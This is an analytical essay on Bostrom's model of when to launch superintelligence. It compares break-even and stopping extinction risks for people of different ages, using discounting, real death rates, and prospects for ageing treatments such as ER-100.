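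The results also depend on when the calculation assumes people die. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before launch, and at a 3% discount rate his formula gives 34% and 78%. If 20-year-olds have an average of 60 years left, a constant rate means that a tenth of them die within about six years. At actual American death rates, that takes about 39 years. A constant rate also implies that some people live far past 100 without any new medicine. Discounting makes those late years almost worthless, so the calculation undervalues life without a launch. For the young, a fixed term of 60 years is more realistic.

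People disagree about whether anyone should discount their own later years. A 20-year-old who cares little about being alive at 70 may be making a mistake. But McMahan's time-relative interest account, on which a person's ties to their later selves weaken over time, gives a reason for a similar discount. If the ties halve every 30 years, as in the earlier illustration, a 1,400-year life is worth about 42 years to an adult today. The break-even risks are then about 23% at age 20 and 80% at age 80, so the conflict between age groups doesn't depend on impatience alone.

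A better quality of life after launch would narrow the gap, because people would enjoy it immediately. If life became twice as good, the break-even risks at a 3% discount rate would rise to 57% for the 20-year-old and 88% for the 80-year-old.

### Aversion to risk

So far, a small chance of a very long life has counted as much as a guaranteed life of the same expected length. Few people think this way. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them at once on tails, and that a modest bonus might not change their minds.

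To allow for this, he assumes that each further year adds less value than the one before. In his main version, the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, so that doubling the length multiplies the value by only 1.67. The figure is the middle of three he takes from health economics, where estimates typically run from 0.65 to 0.85. The formula becomes

break-even risk = 1 − (years without launch ÷ years after a successful launch)^0.74

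A 20-year-old with these preferences would refuse the coin flip unless heads gave about 153 years instead of 60. The table shows how the same risk aversion changes the earlier results.

| Assumption | Age 20, no aversion | Age 20, averse | Age 80, no aversion | Age 80, averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years | 96% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Success adds 20 years | 25% | 19% | 69% | 58% |
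| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 15% | 11% | 76% | 65% |

Everyone becomes more cautious, but the break-even risks for 1,400 undiscounted years remain extremely high because the value of extra life never levels off in the formula. 1,400 years are still about ten times as valuable as 60, and studies of how people value ordinary lifespans can't show whether that is right.

Suppose instead that people see no value in living past 120, and that everyone who survives the launch reaches that age. Success would then be worth 100 years to the 20-year-old and 40 to the 80-year-old, and their break-even risks would be 40% and 78%. So even if medicine could extend life indefinitely, a limit on how many years people value would bring back much of the conflict between young and old.

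Haggstrom, who is 58, thinks most people would refuse to risk extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects they would find it absurd to be asked what probability of extinction they would accept, and would not name even 1%. If he is right, either people are much more averse to risk than the formula allows, or they care about things other than the length and quality of their own lives.

### Two baselines for the same death

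The possibility of life extension also changes how much each person would lose to extinction. Compared with never launching, a 10% extinction risk means an expected loss of 6 years for the 20-year-old and 0.9 years for the 80-year-old, a ratio of more than six to one. But if the launch went well, both would have about 1,400 years. Compared with that outcome, the same risk means an expected loss of about 140 years for each of them, so the young no longer lose more than the old.

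| At a 10% extinction risk | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from extinction, compared with never launching | 6 years | 0.9 years |
| Expected loss from extinction, compared with a successful launch | 140 years | 140 years |
| Net gain from launching instead of never launching | 1,200 years | 1,251 years |

The deprivation account doesn't settle which baseline is right, because the life a person would otherwise have had could be life without a launch or life after a successful one. The same doubt arises when a patient dies on the operating table. She would have had a few more months without the operation, or perhaps twenty years if it had succeeded.

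The useful comparison depends on the decision. A patient choosing whether to have the operation should compare it with going home. If she chooses the operation and the surgeon carelessly kills her, her family will rightly say that he deprived her of the twenty years. Similarly, never launching is the natural baseline for deciding whether to build superintelligence, and a successful launch is the natural baseline for deciding how much care to take if somebody is going to build it anyway. In the second case, halving a 10% risk gives people of every age 70 more expected years. The old then have as much reason as the young to want a safe launch, unless the extra safety takes so long that they die waiting.

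The break-even risk doesn't depend on which outcome serves as the baseline for measuring losses. Launching at a 10% risk gives each person an average of 1,260 years. Without the launch, the 20-year-old would have had 60 years and the 80-year-old 9, so their net gains are 1,200 and 1,251 years whichever baseline is used.

The losses are equal only if medicine would give everybody the same future. If success added only 20 years to each life, extinction would take 80 years from the 20-year-old and 29 from the 80-year-old, compared with a successful launch. The ratio between their losses would fall from more than six to under three, but the young would still lose much more.

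### Future generations

On the impersonal view, these differences among the living hardly matter, because extinction would also prevent every future human life. Bostrom made this argument himself in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) summarizes it in order to oppose it. If humanity spread through space, the future could hold far more than 10²³ lives. Lowering the extinction risk by one part in 12 trillion would therefore save, on average, 8.3 billion future lives, as many as there are people now. On this view, a delay that made the launch even slightly safer would be worth the deaths of everyone who grew old in the meantime.

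Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that those future people are in the same position as Eve. If they never exist, they lose nothing, whereas an old woman who dies a year before a cure for ageing loses a great deal. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Barnett objects that in the impersonal sum, billions of real people like her "effectively become a rounding error". He would reject a view with that result even if he thought AI more dangerous than he does.

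Barnett's essay adds two arguments that don't depend on the person-affecting view. The first is that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, and he thinks people should be very reluctant to accept large and certain harms now for such remote benefits. But this argument is harder to apply to extinction, because we can easily predict that one of its distant effects would be the absence of human beings.

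Barnett's other argument addresses that case. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the Earth empty, but AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive, and might build a civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but it wouldn't leave the future empty, so he thinks their deaths should be weighed against the lives that AI could save. On the impersonal view, this works only if the successors' lives would be worth about as much as human lives. Some critics answer that the successors might not be conscious. Barnett regards that as a confusion about consciousness, but his argument needs more than a possibility that the successors would be conscious, since even a small chance of an empty future would weigh heavily on that view.

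One reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that if earlier generations had taken the person-affecting view, they would have gambled the whole human future on slim chances of immortality. If they had lost, nobody alive today would have been born. A strict defender of the view has to say that this would have been no loss to us, which many people find hard to believe.

A view that balances the interests of present and future people has to limit the future's total influence, because giving each future person a small weight isn't enough. If each of 10²³ future lives counted for a billionth of a present one, together they would still outweigh the living by about 12,000 to one. Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has a share of the votes and none can win merely because it involves larger numbers. He also argues that governments act more as if they served their present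 citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live.

Even if only people alive today count, a calculation of life expectancy leaves out how extinction would harm those who care about what outlasts them. Because of that harm, an old person might accept only a much lower risk than the break-even figure of 99%.

Even if only people now alive count, faster AI development is not always better. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Arithmetic supports both judgments. Among people now alive, a ten-point reduction would save an expected 830 million lives, far more than the 62 million or so people who die in a year. A one-point reduction would save 83 million, far fewer than the 620 million or so who would die in a decade at the present rate (Barnett's own figure is nearly a billion).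 Superintelligence could not save all of those 620 million, but most of them would be old, whereas the 83 million would come from every age group.

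## When would a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old each want the risk to be taken?

Besides launching superintelligence today or never launching it, another option is to wait a few years. Waiting would give researchers time to make it safer, which would lower the extinction risk for everyone still alive at launch. But some people would die during the wait, and old people would be the most likely to die.

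### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom sets out this trade-off in an appendix to his paper. Before launch, people die at a constant yearly rate, m₀. After a successful launch, they die at a much lower rate, m₁, which he sets at 1 in 1,400. Safety work cuts the extinction risk by the same percentage every year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

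Someone with an average of 40 years left has a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. Launching today gives this person an 80% chance of 1,400 years, or 1,120 expected years. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, which adds 28 expected years (2% of 1,400), and the person also lives through the year of waiting, for a total gain of 29 years. But the person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which loses 28 expected years (2.5% of 1,120), so waiting is only slightly better than launching today. Waiting a second year is not worthwhile, because the risk falls by only 1.8 points and the launch that the person might miss has become more valuable.

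The general rule is that waiting pays as long as

extinction risk > (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to an r of 0.105. The rule comes from the same comparison over a very short wait. With p as the current extinction risk, each year of waiting adds one year of life plus r × p of a life after launch, and it costs m₀ × (1 − p) of such a life. A life after launch lasts 1 ÷ m₁ years on average, so the gain equals the loss when

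m₁ + r × p = m₀ × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the right-hand side of the rule. It can be called the stopping risk, the extinction risk at which further waiting no longer pays. The time a person should wait is then

years of waiting = ln(initial risk ÷ stopping risk) ÷ r

The table shows the results for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Average years left | Death rate per year | Stopping risk | Best wait |
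|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | 4 years |
| 40 | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| 9 | 11.1% | 51% | None |

The stopping risk is much lower than the break-even risk, which is 97% for someone with 40 years left. A launch at a 50% risk would be better for that person than no launch ever, but worse than a launch a few years later at a lower risk.

Bostrom calculates the best wait before launch for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, always for a person with 40 years left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 5%, launching immediately is best unless safety improves much faster. Long waits make sense mainly when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. A short wait is enough when the risk falls very fast, and waiting achieves little when it hardly falls at all.

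### Real death rates by age

In these results, a 20-year-old with 60 years left wants to wait only four years longer than an 80-year-old. The difference is this small because the model assumes a constant death rate for each person. That puts too many deaths in the near future, which exaggerates the risk of dying while waiting, far more for the young. The model gives a 20-year-old an annual death rate of 1.7%, about 23 times the actual rate in the life table by Arias and colleagues. Its rate for an 80-year-old is 11.1%, about 2.4 times the actual rate.

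The stopping rule still works with real death rates, because whether to wait a little longer depends on the chance of dying in that time. The only change is that m₀ rises with age. The table applies both methods to the same 20% risk, which falls by 10% a year.

| Age today | Best wait, constant rate | Risk at launch | Best wait, real rates | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 years | 13% | 23 years | 1.7% |
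| 40 | 10 months | 18% | 15 years | 4% |
| 60 | None | 20% | 6 years | 11% |
| 80 | None | 20% | None | 20% |

The 20-year-old would now wait until the age of 43. The 80-year-old's stopping risk drops from 51% to 30% but remains above 20%, so the 80-year-old would still launch at once. The gap between their preferred dates grows from four years to 23, so using an average death rate hides most of the conflict between them.

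If the risk started at 50%, even the 80-year-old would wait about three years. The 20-year-old would wait between 28 and 29.

The next table shows how much is at stake for each of them. It gives their expected years of life from today, including the years before launch, for different launch dates.

| Age today | Launch now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,120 | 1,235 | 1,300 | 1,351 |
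| 40 | 1,120 | 1,225 | 1,276 | 1,274 |
| 60 | 1,120 | 1,177 | 1,157 | 927 |
| 80 | 1,120 | 921 | 577 | 58 |

A ten-year delay leaves the 20-year-old with 180 more expected years and the 80-year-old with 543 fewer. Even a 60-year-old would be slightly better off waiting ten years than launching at once. The conflict is mostly between the very old and everyone else, because at American death rates and a 20% risk, only people over about 75 would want to launch at once.

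Health can matter more than age, too. A 20-year-old whose doctors expect them to die in about six months has a stopping risk of 95%, far above that of an average 80-year-old.

Bostrom writes that the old and the sick should prefer earlier dates, other things equal, and that the young can tolerate longer delays. But his calculations use one death rate for everyone, which affects his results both for particular ages and for humanity as a whole. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 207 million deaths annually among 8.3 billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75%. At 0.75%, the stopping risk for the world's population falls from 19% to 6%, and the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

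One reader who reran the model in Bostrom's paper also got a delay of 11 years, but did so by keeping the original death rate and assuming that people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Real death rates give a similar delay without that sacrifice.

### How fast safety improves

The conflict between young and old also depends on how fast safety work progresses. The table uses real death rates and an initial risk of 20%.

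| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at 20 | Risk at launch | Best wait at 80 | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 years | 16% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 23 years | 1.7% | None | 20% |
| 50% | 8.5 years | Under 0.1% | 1.5 years | 7% |

When the risk falls by only 1% a year, the 20-year-old would still wait 25 years, but the wait would add only about 43 expected years, compared with 234 at the middle rate. When the risk halves every year, the 80-year-old also wants a delay. At a 20% risk, an 80-year-old benefits from waiting if the risk falls by more than about 17% a year, while at a 10% risk it has to fall by about a third a year.

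Bostrom expects safety work to be fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help, whereas before they could study only its predecessors. He supposes that progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, slower for several more years, and then very slow. For many initial levels of risk, this favours building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it.

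If he is right about the pattern, a short pause at that stage could suit both the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old. But the 80-year-old would want to reach the pause as soon as possible, while the 20-year-old could accept slower development if the extra time made the system any safer.

Researchers could also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows the initial risk, but a series of imperfect tests gives some evidence of it. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Given the same test results, an 80-year-old might still want to launch sooner than a 20-year-old, because the older person would accept a higher remaining risk.

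Better medicine would reduce the conflict even without superintelligence. If a new treatment gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, their stopping risk would fall from 30% to 7%, and they would want to wait too. New dangers that raised everyone's death rate would make waiting less attractive at every age. Bostrom mentions engineered weapons and war as threats that might grow just before superintelligence arrives.

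### Impatience for a better life

So far, a year of life before launch has counted as much as a year after it. On that assumption, a 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting, because life before launch is just as good as life after it and nearly as safe. Discounting later years at 3% only raises the 20-year-old's best wait from 23 years to about 25, and the 80-year-old would still launch at once.

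The 20-year-old would want to launch much sooner if life after launch would also be better. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, the 20-year-old's best wait drops to about five years. If life became ten times as good, the 20-year-old's stopping risk would be just over 20%, so both the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old would launch immediately. At that discount rate, each year of delay reduces the present value of the better life by about 3%, even for someone in no danger of dying.

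A 20-year-old would therefore wait a long time only if they value distant years almost as much as near ones, or don't expect life to improve dramatically. A 20-year-old who is content with life has good reason to wait for a safer launch, but one living in poverty or chronic pain might reasonably choose a much earlier date.

### A simulation from 2023

In the real world, nobody can freely choose the launch date. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* treats the date as uncertain. Its 2023 Monte Carlo simulation generates many possible futures at random and counts how often each outcome occurs. In the simulation, an American born in 2001 has a 10% chance of dying before general AI arrives and a 35% chance of being killed by it.

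In each simulated future, general AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the danger is greater if it arrives early. If people survive, there is an 80% chance that medicine solves ageing, which takes another five years on average. Until then, people keep dying at the old rates.

The other outcomes for an American born in 2001 are:

- a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved
- an 11% chance of surviving the arrival of AI but dying because nobody ever solves ageing
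- a 1% chance of surviving it but dying before the solution comes

For people born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes are death from AI and living to see ageing solved. If the midpoint for AI's arrival is 2056 instead of 2034, and the risk is lower, falling from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060, the most likely outcomes are dying before AI arrives and living to see ageing solved.

The author doesn't see these results as a reason to hurry. In the simulation, speeding up AI makes people more likely to live until it arrives, but also more likely to die when it does. The author thinks healthy living could raise a person's chance of living until AI arrives by about one percentage point, without making AI more dangerous. Safety work could help everyone. Cutting the extinction risk by one in a million would save, on average, about 8,000 of the people now alive, and the author expects one person's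 work to achieve at least a few times that. The author thinks even most purely selfish people would do better with these options than by speeding up AI.

This is a good argument about how to spend one's time, since hardly anyone can change the arrival date much alone, but it doesn't show that an earlier date would be bad for everybody. Suppose AI is due in eight years with a 20% risk of extinction, and launching it a year earlier would raise the risk to 22%. At the death rates reported by Arias and colleagues, the earlier date would raise an 80-year-old's chance of being alive after the launch from 45% to 49% and lower a 25-year-old's from 79% to 77%.

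The author's case against speeding up also assumes that a later arrival is always safer. The author admits this may be wrong, for example if a delay by the leading laboratories let other developers catch up.

### If forecasts change

Forecasts of the arrival date greatly affect the simulation's results for old people but have much less effect on young people's chances of living until then. At current American death rates, an 80-year-old has an 85% chance of being alive in three years, a 56% chance in eight and almost no chance in thirty. For a 25-year-old, the chances are more than 99%, 99% and 93%.

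If forecasters now expected general AI earlier than they did in 2023, fewer people in the simulation would die before it arrived, and the dividing line around 1970 would move to earlier birth years. But more people would die from AI, because the author assumes that an early arrival is more dangerous. With a later forecast, more people would die before general AI arrived and fewer would die from it. Many of today's older people would then have little chance of living to see it turn out well or badly.

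### Could people postpone the launch for ever?

Today's young people will grow old, but new young people will replace them. A reader of Bostrom's paper asked whether this leads to an endless delay. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left and, under the model, it is best to wait three years before launching. A year later, some old people have died and babies have been born, so the average is again 40 years. If it is again best to wait three years, and this repeats every year, the launch never happens.

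This example leaves out the fact that the risk falls over time. With a constant death rate and a 20% risk, someone with 60 years left would wait four years. A year later the risk is 18%, and a different person who then has 60 years left would wait only three. The launch therefore happens on the original date, even though different people are making the decision. If a year of safety work had achieved nothing and no progress was expected, then in the model, launching immediately would be best at any risk below about 96%.

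The problem returns when we use real death rates. American 20-year-olds have a death rate of about 1 in 1,400 a year, the same as Bostrom assumes for everyone after launch, so they lose nothing by waiting another year, however small the remaining risk. The table compares the launch date that people of each age today would choose for themselves with the date the launch would come if whoever was that age at the time always made the decision.

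| Age | Best wait for people of that age today | Wait if people of that age always decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 years | For ever |
| 40 | 15 years | 25 years |
| 60 | 6 years | 10 years |
| 80 | None | None |

A less extreme version lets each group of 20-year-olds keep control until its preferred date and then hand the decision to the next group. The first group would wait 23 years, the second another 11, and the third about seven more. The delays get shorter as the risk falls, but each new group has a reason to wait a little longer.

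The result that 20-year-olds would wait forever depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If superintelligence also prevented enough accidents and diseases to halve the death rate after launch, a permanent group of 20-year-olds would wait about 39 years. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, they would wait only about five years. So in most versions of the model, falling risk prevents an endless delay, but young decision-makers may still choose a launch date that most old people won't live to see.

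Bostrom discusses a similar possibility in a footnote. He gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off, because people often give too much weight to immediate discomfort. A society might likewise decide "not today" each time the launch date arrived. He adds that this could happen even if everyone were consistent, provided that the people in charge were never very old or very sick. Each group in charge might prefer to wait decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay might have replaced it.

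He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this. The danger would be greater if a single developer dominated the field, or if an international body had wide discretion over the launch date. People in such positions are more likely to be 40 or 60 than 20, so in this example they would launch after roughly 10 to 25 years. Even with the shorter delay, 56% of today's American 80-year-olds would die before the launch.

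## Would successful AI extend the lives of people who are already old?

The calculations so far mostly assume that everyone who survives a successful launch can expect another 1,400 years, because medicine immediately gives them a young adult's death rate. But an 80-year-old would get those years only if someone found a way to treat ageing and the treatment reached them in time.

### Can medicine treat ageing?

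Kuruc and Manley describe ageing as damage that builds up in cells faster than the body can repair it. Its speed varies between species. Healthy lifespans differ more than a hundredfold among mammals, and naked mole rats can stay healthy ten times longer than most other rodents. Researchers have also slowed ageing in animals. The drug rapamycin has lengthened healthy life in every animal model they have tried it on, including a 25% increase in mice.

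There is much less evidence in humans, whose natural repair mechanisms are already far better than those of mice. Kuruc and Manley cite a survey of experts in which fewer than half moderately or strongly agreed that biologists understand the basic mechanisms of ageing relatively well. They think it is too early in the research even to know how hard it will be to find treatments.

Slowing ageing would do little for people who are already old. Kuruc and Manley analyse a treatment that postpones decline by 20 years but doesn't change how long the decline lasts once it begins, so someone already far into it would gain little. Even if a treatment stopped ageing completely, an 80-year-old would still have a 4.6% chance of dying each year. The table shows how long Americans would live on average if they kept their current death rate, and the break-even risk of a launch that stopped ageing at once.

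| Age | Years left now | Years left if ageing stopped | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 1,400 | 96% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 113 | 79% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 21.2 | 56% |

In this case the 20-year-old could accept a higher risk than the 80-year-old, which reverses the usual result. If later years are discounted at 3%, the 80-year-old's break-even risk is again higher, at 39% against 15% for the 20-year-old, but that is only about half the 76% it would be with full rejuvenation. The claim that older people gain the most therefore depends largely on medicine that can make old bodies young again.

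In 2026, doctors began testing a treatment of this kind in people. Life Biosciences, a Boston biotechnology company, uses three proteins that control gene activity to return damaged cells to a younger state. The method builds on Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can turn adult cells back into an embryo-like state, but this can also make them grow into tumours. According to the Chinese news report *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (凤凰网, 2026), the company leaves out the gene most closely linked to cancer and takes the cells only part of the way back. Patients receive an injection into the eye, then take a daily antibiotic for eight weeks to activate the treatment.

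*World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June that the first participant had received the treatment, called ER-100. In October the company presented results for three people with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appears safe so far and that two of the three show early signs of better vision. An independent safety board has allowed the company to triple the dose for the next group.

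These results are encouraging, but three patients are too few to show that the treatment works, especially because people's scores on vision tests vary from one visit to the next. The eye is also small and fairly isolated. Rejuvenating a whole person would mean treating many kinds of tissue without causing cancer in any of them.

### What more intelligence could speed up

Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously and "restore the weak and sick to full youthful vigor". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, objects to such promises and to the charge that people who oppose superintelligence are "pro-death". One commenter replied that a superintelligence could learn from trillions of experiments on tiny laboratory chips, and might simulate human biology accurately enough to replace trials that would take decades.

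An AI system can read all the published research, propose treatments and design molecules much faster than people can, and robots could run many experiments at once. But nobody knows whether a simulation could predict how a drug will affect an old person over ten years, and researchers would need data from real people to check its predictions.

David Wood, who runs a charity that funds research on ageing, thinks missing data is already the main obstacle. In *Removing the pressure to rush* (Wood, 2026), he points out that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had collected over five decades. There is no similar collection of data on how animals respond to many anti-ageing treatments given together. Wood thinks today's AI could make good use of such data and that a more capable system would still need it.

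Human trials are the hardest step to shorten. The official record of the ER-100 trial, which the website Tundra Space reproduces, lists 18 participants, follow-up of up to five years and a completion date of March 2032. The trial is only a first test of safety in one organ. Greater intelligence might help researchers choose a better drug to test, but it can't shorten five years of follow-up.

Trials in old people could still give some answers quickly. Suppose researchers gave a treatment to 1,000 Americans aged 80 and compared them with 1,000 untreated Americans of the same age. About 46 of the untreated people would die within a year. If the treatment halved the death rate, only about 23 of the treated people would die, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would need about 65,000 untreated 20-year-olds to see 46 deaths in a year. Trials in old people could therefore show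 within a year or two that a powerful treatment works, although a side effect such as slow-growing cancer might take much longer to appear. An 80-year-old with a year to live might reasonably accept that risk.

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take more time to reach many people. Yet in his models, death rates fall on the day of a successful launch. Superintelligence might greatly shorten the delay, but it is unlikely to remove it.

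### The wait after launch

How much a delay matters depends on how likely a person is to die during it. Suppose that after a successful launch, treatment takes another τ years on average and is equally likely to arrive in any year, however long people have already waited. With τ = 5, there is a 63% chance that it arrives within five years and a 14% chance that it takes more than ten. This is called an exponential distribution. If a person's yearly mortality rate is h, death and treatment are in a race, with death arriving at a rate of h and treatment at a rate of 1/τ. The chance that treatment comes first is its share of the combined rate:

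chance of living to receive treatment = (1/τ) ÷ (1/τ + h) = 1 ÷ (1 + hτ)

Someone with an average of nine years left has a constant death rate of 1 in 9 per year, so with τ = 5 their chance of living long enough to benefit is 1 ÷ (1 + 5/9), or 64%. For someone with four years left, such as an 80-year-old with a serious illness, it is 44%. If the chance that anyone solves ageing is 80%, as in the simulation in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the person with nine years left has a 51% chance of benefiting.

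Like the timing models, the formula assumes a constant death rate, which overstates deaths in the first few years. The table compares the formula with estimates that use actual American death rates.

| Average wait for treatment | Age 80, constant rate | Age 80, actual rates | Age 20, actual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 64% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 10 years | 47% | 55% | 98% |
| 20 years | 31% | 35% | 92% |

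A long wait for treatment therefore lowers the break-even risk far more for the 80-year-old than for the 20-year-old. With later years discounted at 3%, a five-year average wait lowers the 80-year-old's break-even risk from 76% to about 69%, and a 20-year wait lowers it to about 50%. A 20-year wait lowers the 20-year-old's from 15% to 13%.

If treatment arrives some time after launch, an 80-year-old has less reason to prefer launching to never launching, but more reason to want any launch to happen soon. If the launch is postponed by a year, they will be 81 when the wait for treatment begins, and less likely to survive it. Suppose safety work reduces the extinction risk by a tenth each year. If treatment is available immediately after launch, an 80-year-old should stop postponing the launch once the risk has fallen to 30%. If treatment takes another five years on average, they should stop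 at about 40%.

### Who would get the treatment?

New medicines often take years to reach poor people. Combination drugs for HIV became standard in rich countries in the late 1990s, but a decade later most people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them still couldn't get them. The very old can also miss out, because trials often exclude them. The ER-100 trial, for example, accepts patients only up to age 85.

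Waiting longer for treatment does more harm in countries where old people die sooner. The average 80-year-old has 11.1 years left in Japan and 4.8 in Mali. If treatment took five years on average to rech both countries, the formula above gives the Japanese person a 69% chance of living to receive it and the Malian 49%. If the average wait in Mali were 15 years, the Malian's chance would fall to 24%.

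How many people the treatments helped would depend greatly on their price. Bostrom acknowledges that expensive treatments would have trouble making a difference worldwide. A superintelligence might make them very cheap, but whoever controlled it would also have to share them. One reader of his paper feared that a few powerful people might use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Another replied that even selfish people might help others if it cost them almost nothing. If so, cheap pills would probably spread much further than a treatment that needed months of hospital care.

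Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a particular old person would get effective treatment, but the table shows how much that chance matters. It assumes that a successful launch gives a person some chance of immediate rejuvenation and 1,400 more years of life, and otherwise leaves them with the years they would have had anyway.

| Chance of getting the treatment | Break-even risk at 20 | Break-even risk at 80 | At 20, discounted at 3% | At 80, discounted at 3% |
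|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 99% | 15% | 76% |
| 50% | 92% | 99% | 8% | 61% |
| 10% | 69% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 18% | 61% | 0.2% | 3% |

If every year counts equally, a 1% chance of treatment justifies an extinction risk of up to 61% for the 80-year-old, because 1% of 1,400 years adds 14 expected years to the nine they have now. Few people would make such a bet. Doubts about treatment matter much more when future years are discounted, and an 80-year-old who thinks the chance is 10% should then refuse any extinction risk above 24%. Both limits would be higher if the launch also improved life in other ways.

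### Life extension without superintelligence

Medicine might also learn to treat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom models this possibility by assuming that death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as developers can launch superintelligence, whether or not they do. In the scenario below, they can already launch it. Safety work then reduces the extinction risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for another five years and 2% after that. Life after launch is twice as good, people are averse to risk, and the discount rate is 3% unless the table gives another. The table shows the best length of pause before launch.

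| Initial extinction risk | Death rates unchanged | Death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 | The same fall, discount rate of 1.5% | Death rates double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years | 3 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

Several of the pauses last 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points. At a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, the fall in death rates doesn't change the length of the pause. People no longer have much reason to fear dying while they wait, but they are still impatient for a better life, and the easiest safety gains come early. The much longer pauses in the fourth column are partly due to the lower discount rate, not just better medicine.

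People who were confident that the medicine was coming might choose to wait longer even before it existed. Bostrom imagines the rate of age-related decline falling by 90% within five years. He suggests that people could then wait 50 years for a safer launch at less than the risk of death they now face in ten. They would live five years at today's death rates and 45 years at a tenth of them, which adds up to the risk of 9.5 years at today's rates. But this works only if death rates also fall by 90%. An 80-year-old whose ageing merely slowed would still have a death rate of at least 4.6% a year, and so less than a 10% chance of surviving 50 years.

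A reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely progress in longevity medicine is. The paper examines many rates of safety progress in detail, but treats the most obvious alternative way of saving lives as a side case. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that technical progress has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and sees this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He also mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He thinks it may already work, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He gave no probability for a breakthrough in treating ageing.

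The objection is strong because the missing probability matters a great deal to the young. Suppose there is a 50% chance that full rejuvenation becomes available in 20 years without superintelligence. Then a 20-year-old has about 720 expected years without a launch, and their break-even risk falls from 96% to about 48%. An 80-year-old has only about a 4% chance of living another 20 years, so their break-even risk falls only from 99% to about 97%. A breakthrough decades away would therefore widen the disagreement between them, because only the young would be likely to live to see it.

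Progress that reached today's old people would have the opposite effect, because they too would have time to wait for a safer launch. If safety work reduced the extinction risk by a tenth each year, even a treatment that only gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 75-year-olds would lower their stopping risk from 30% to about 20%.

### Funding ageing research to make AI safer

Wood wants people to fund ageing research partly because he thinks visible progress would make them more careful about superintelligence. He argues that people who see no hope of treating ageing by ordinary means are more willing to gamble on it. He proposes to start with mice. His charity, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, wants to at least double the remaining lifespan of ordinary 18-month-old mice, which would normally live to about 30 months. He compares this to treating 50-year-olds who would normally live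 to 80 so that they live to 110.

The foundation's first experiment, between 2023 and 2025, combined four treatments. Wood reports that their benefits added up but fell short of the goal. The second, now in a pilot phase, will combine eight. He thinks success is more likely in a later experiment, which could finish by the end of 2030. In one scenario, which he stresses is not a firm prediction, affordable treatments make people with a biological age of 60 or more at least five years younger by 2035, and at least ten years younger by 2040. Only about half of today's American 80-year-olds will be alive in 2035, and fewer than a quarter in 2040.

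Wood's claim about what drives AI developers is the weakest part of the argument. He says he has often heard people defend haste by pointing to deaths from ageing, but he has no survey of developers showing how common this motive is. He also accepts that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries matter. Success in mice might even have the opposite effect and encourage haste, if it convinced people that ageing was curable and that a more powerful AI would cure it sooner. Wood also has an interest in the outcome, since his article asks readers to donate to the foundation that employs him.

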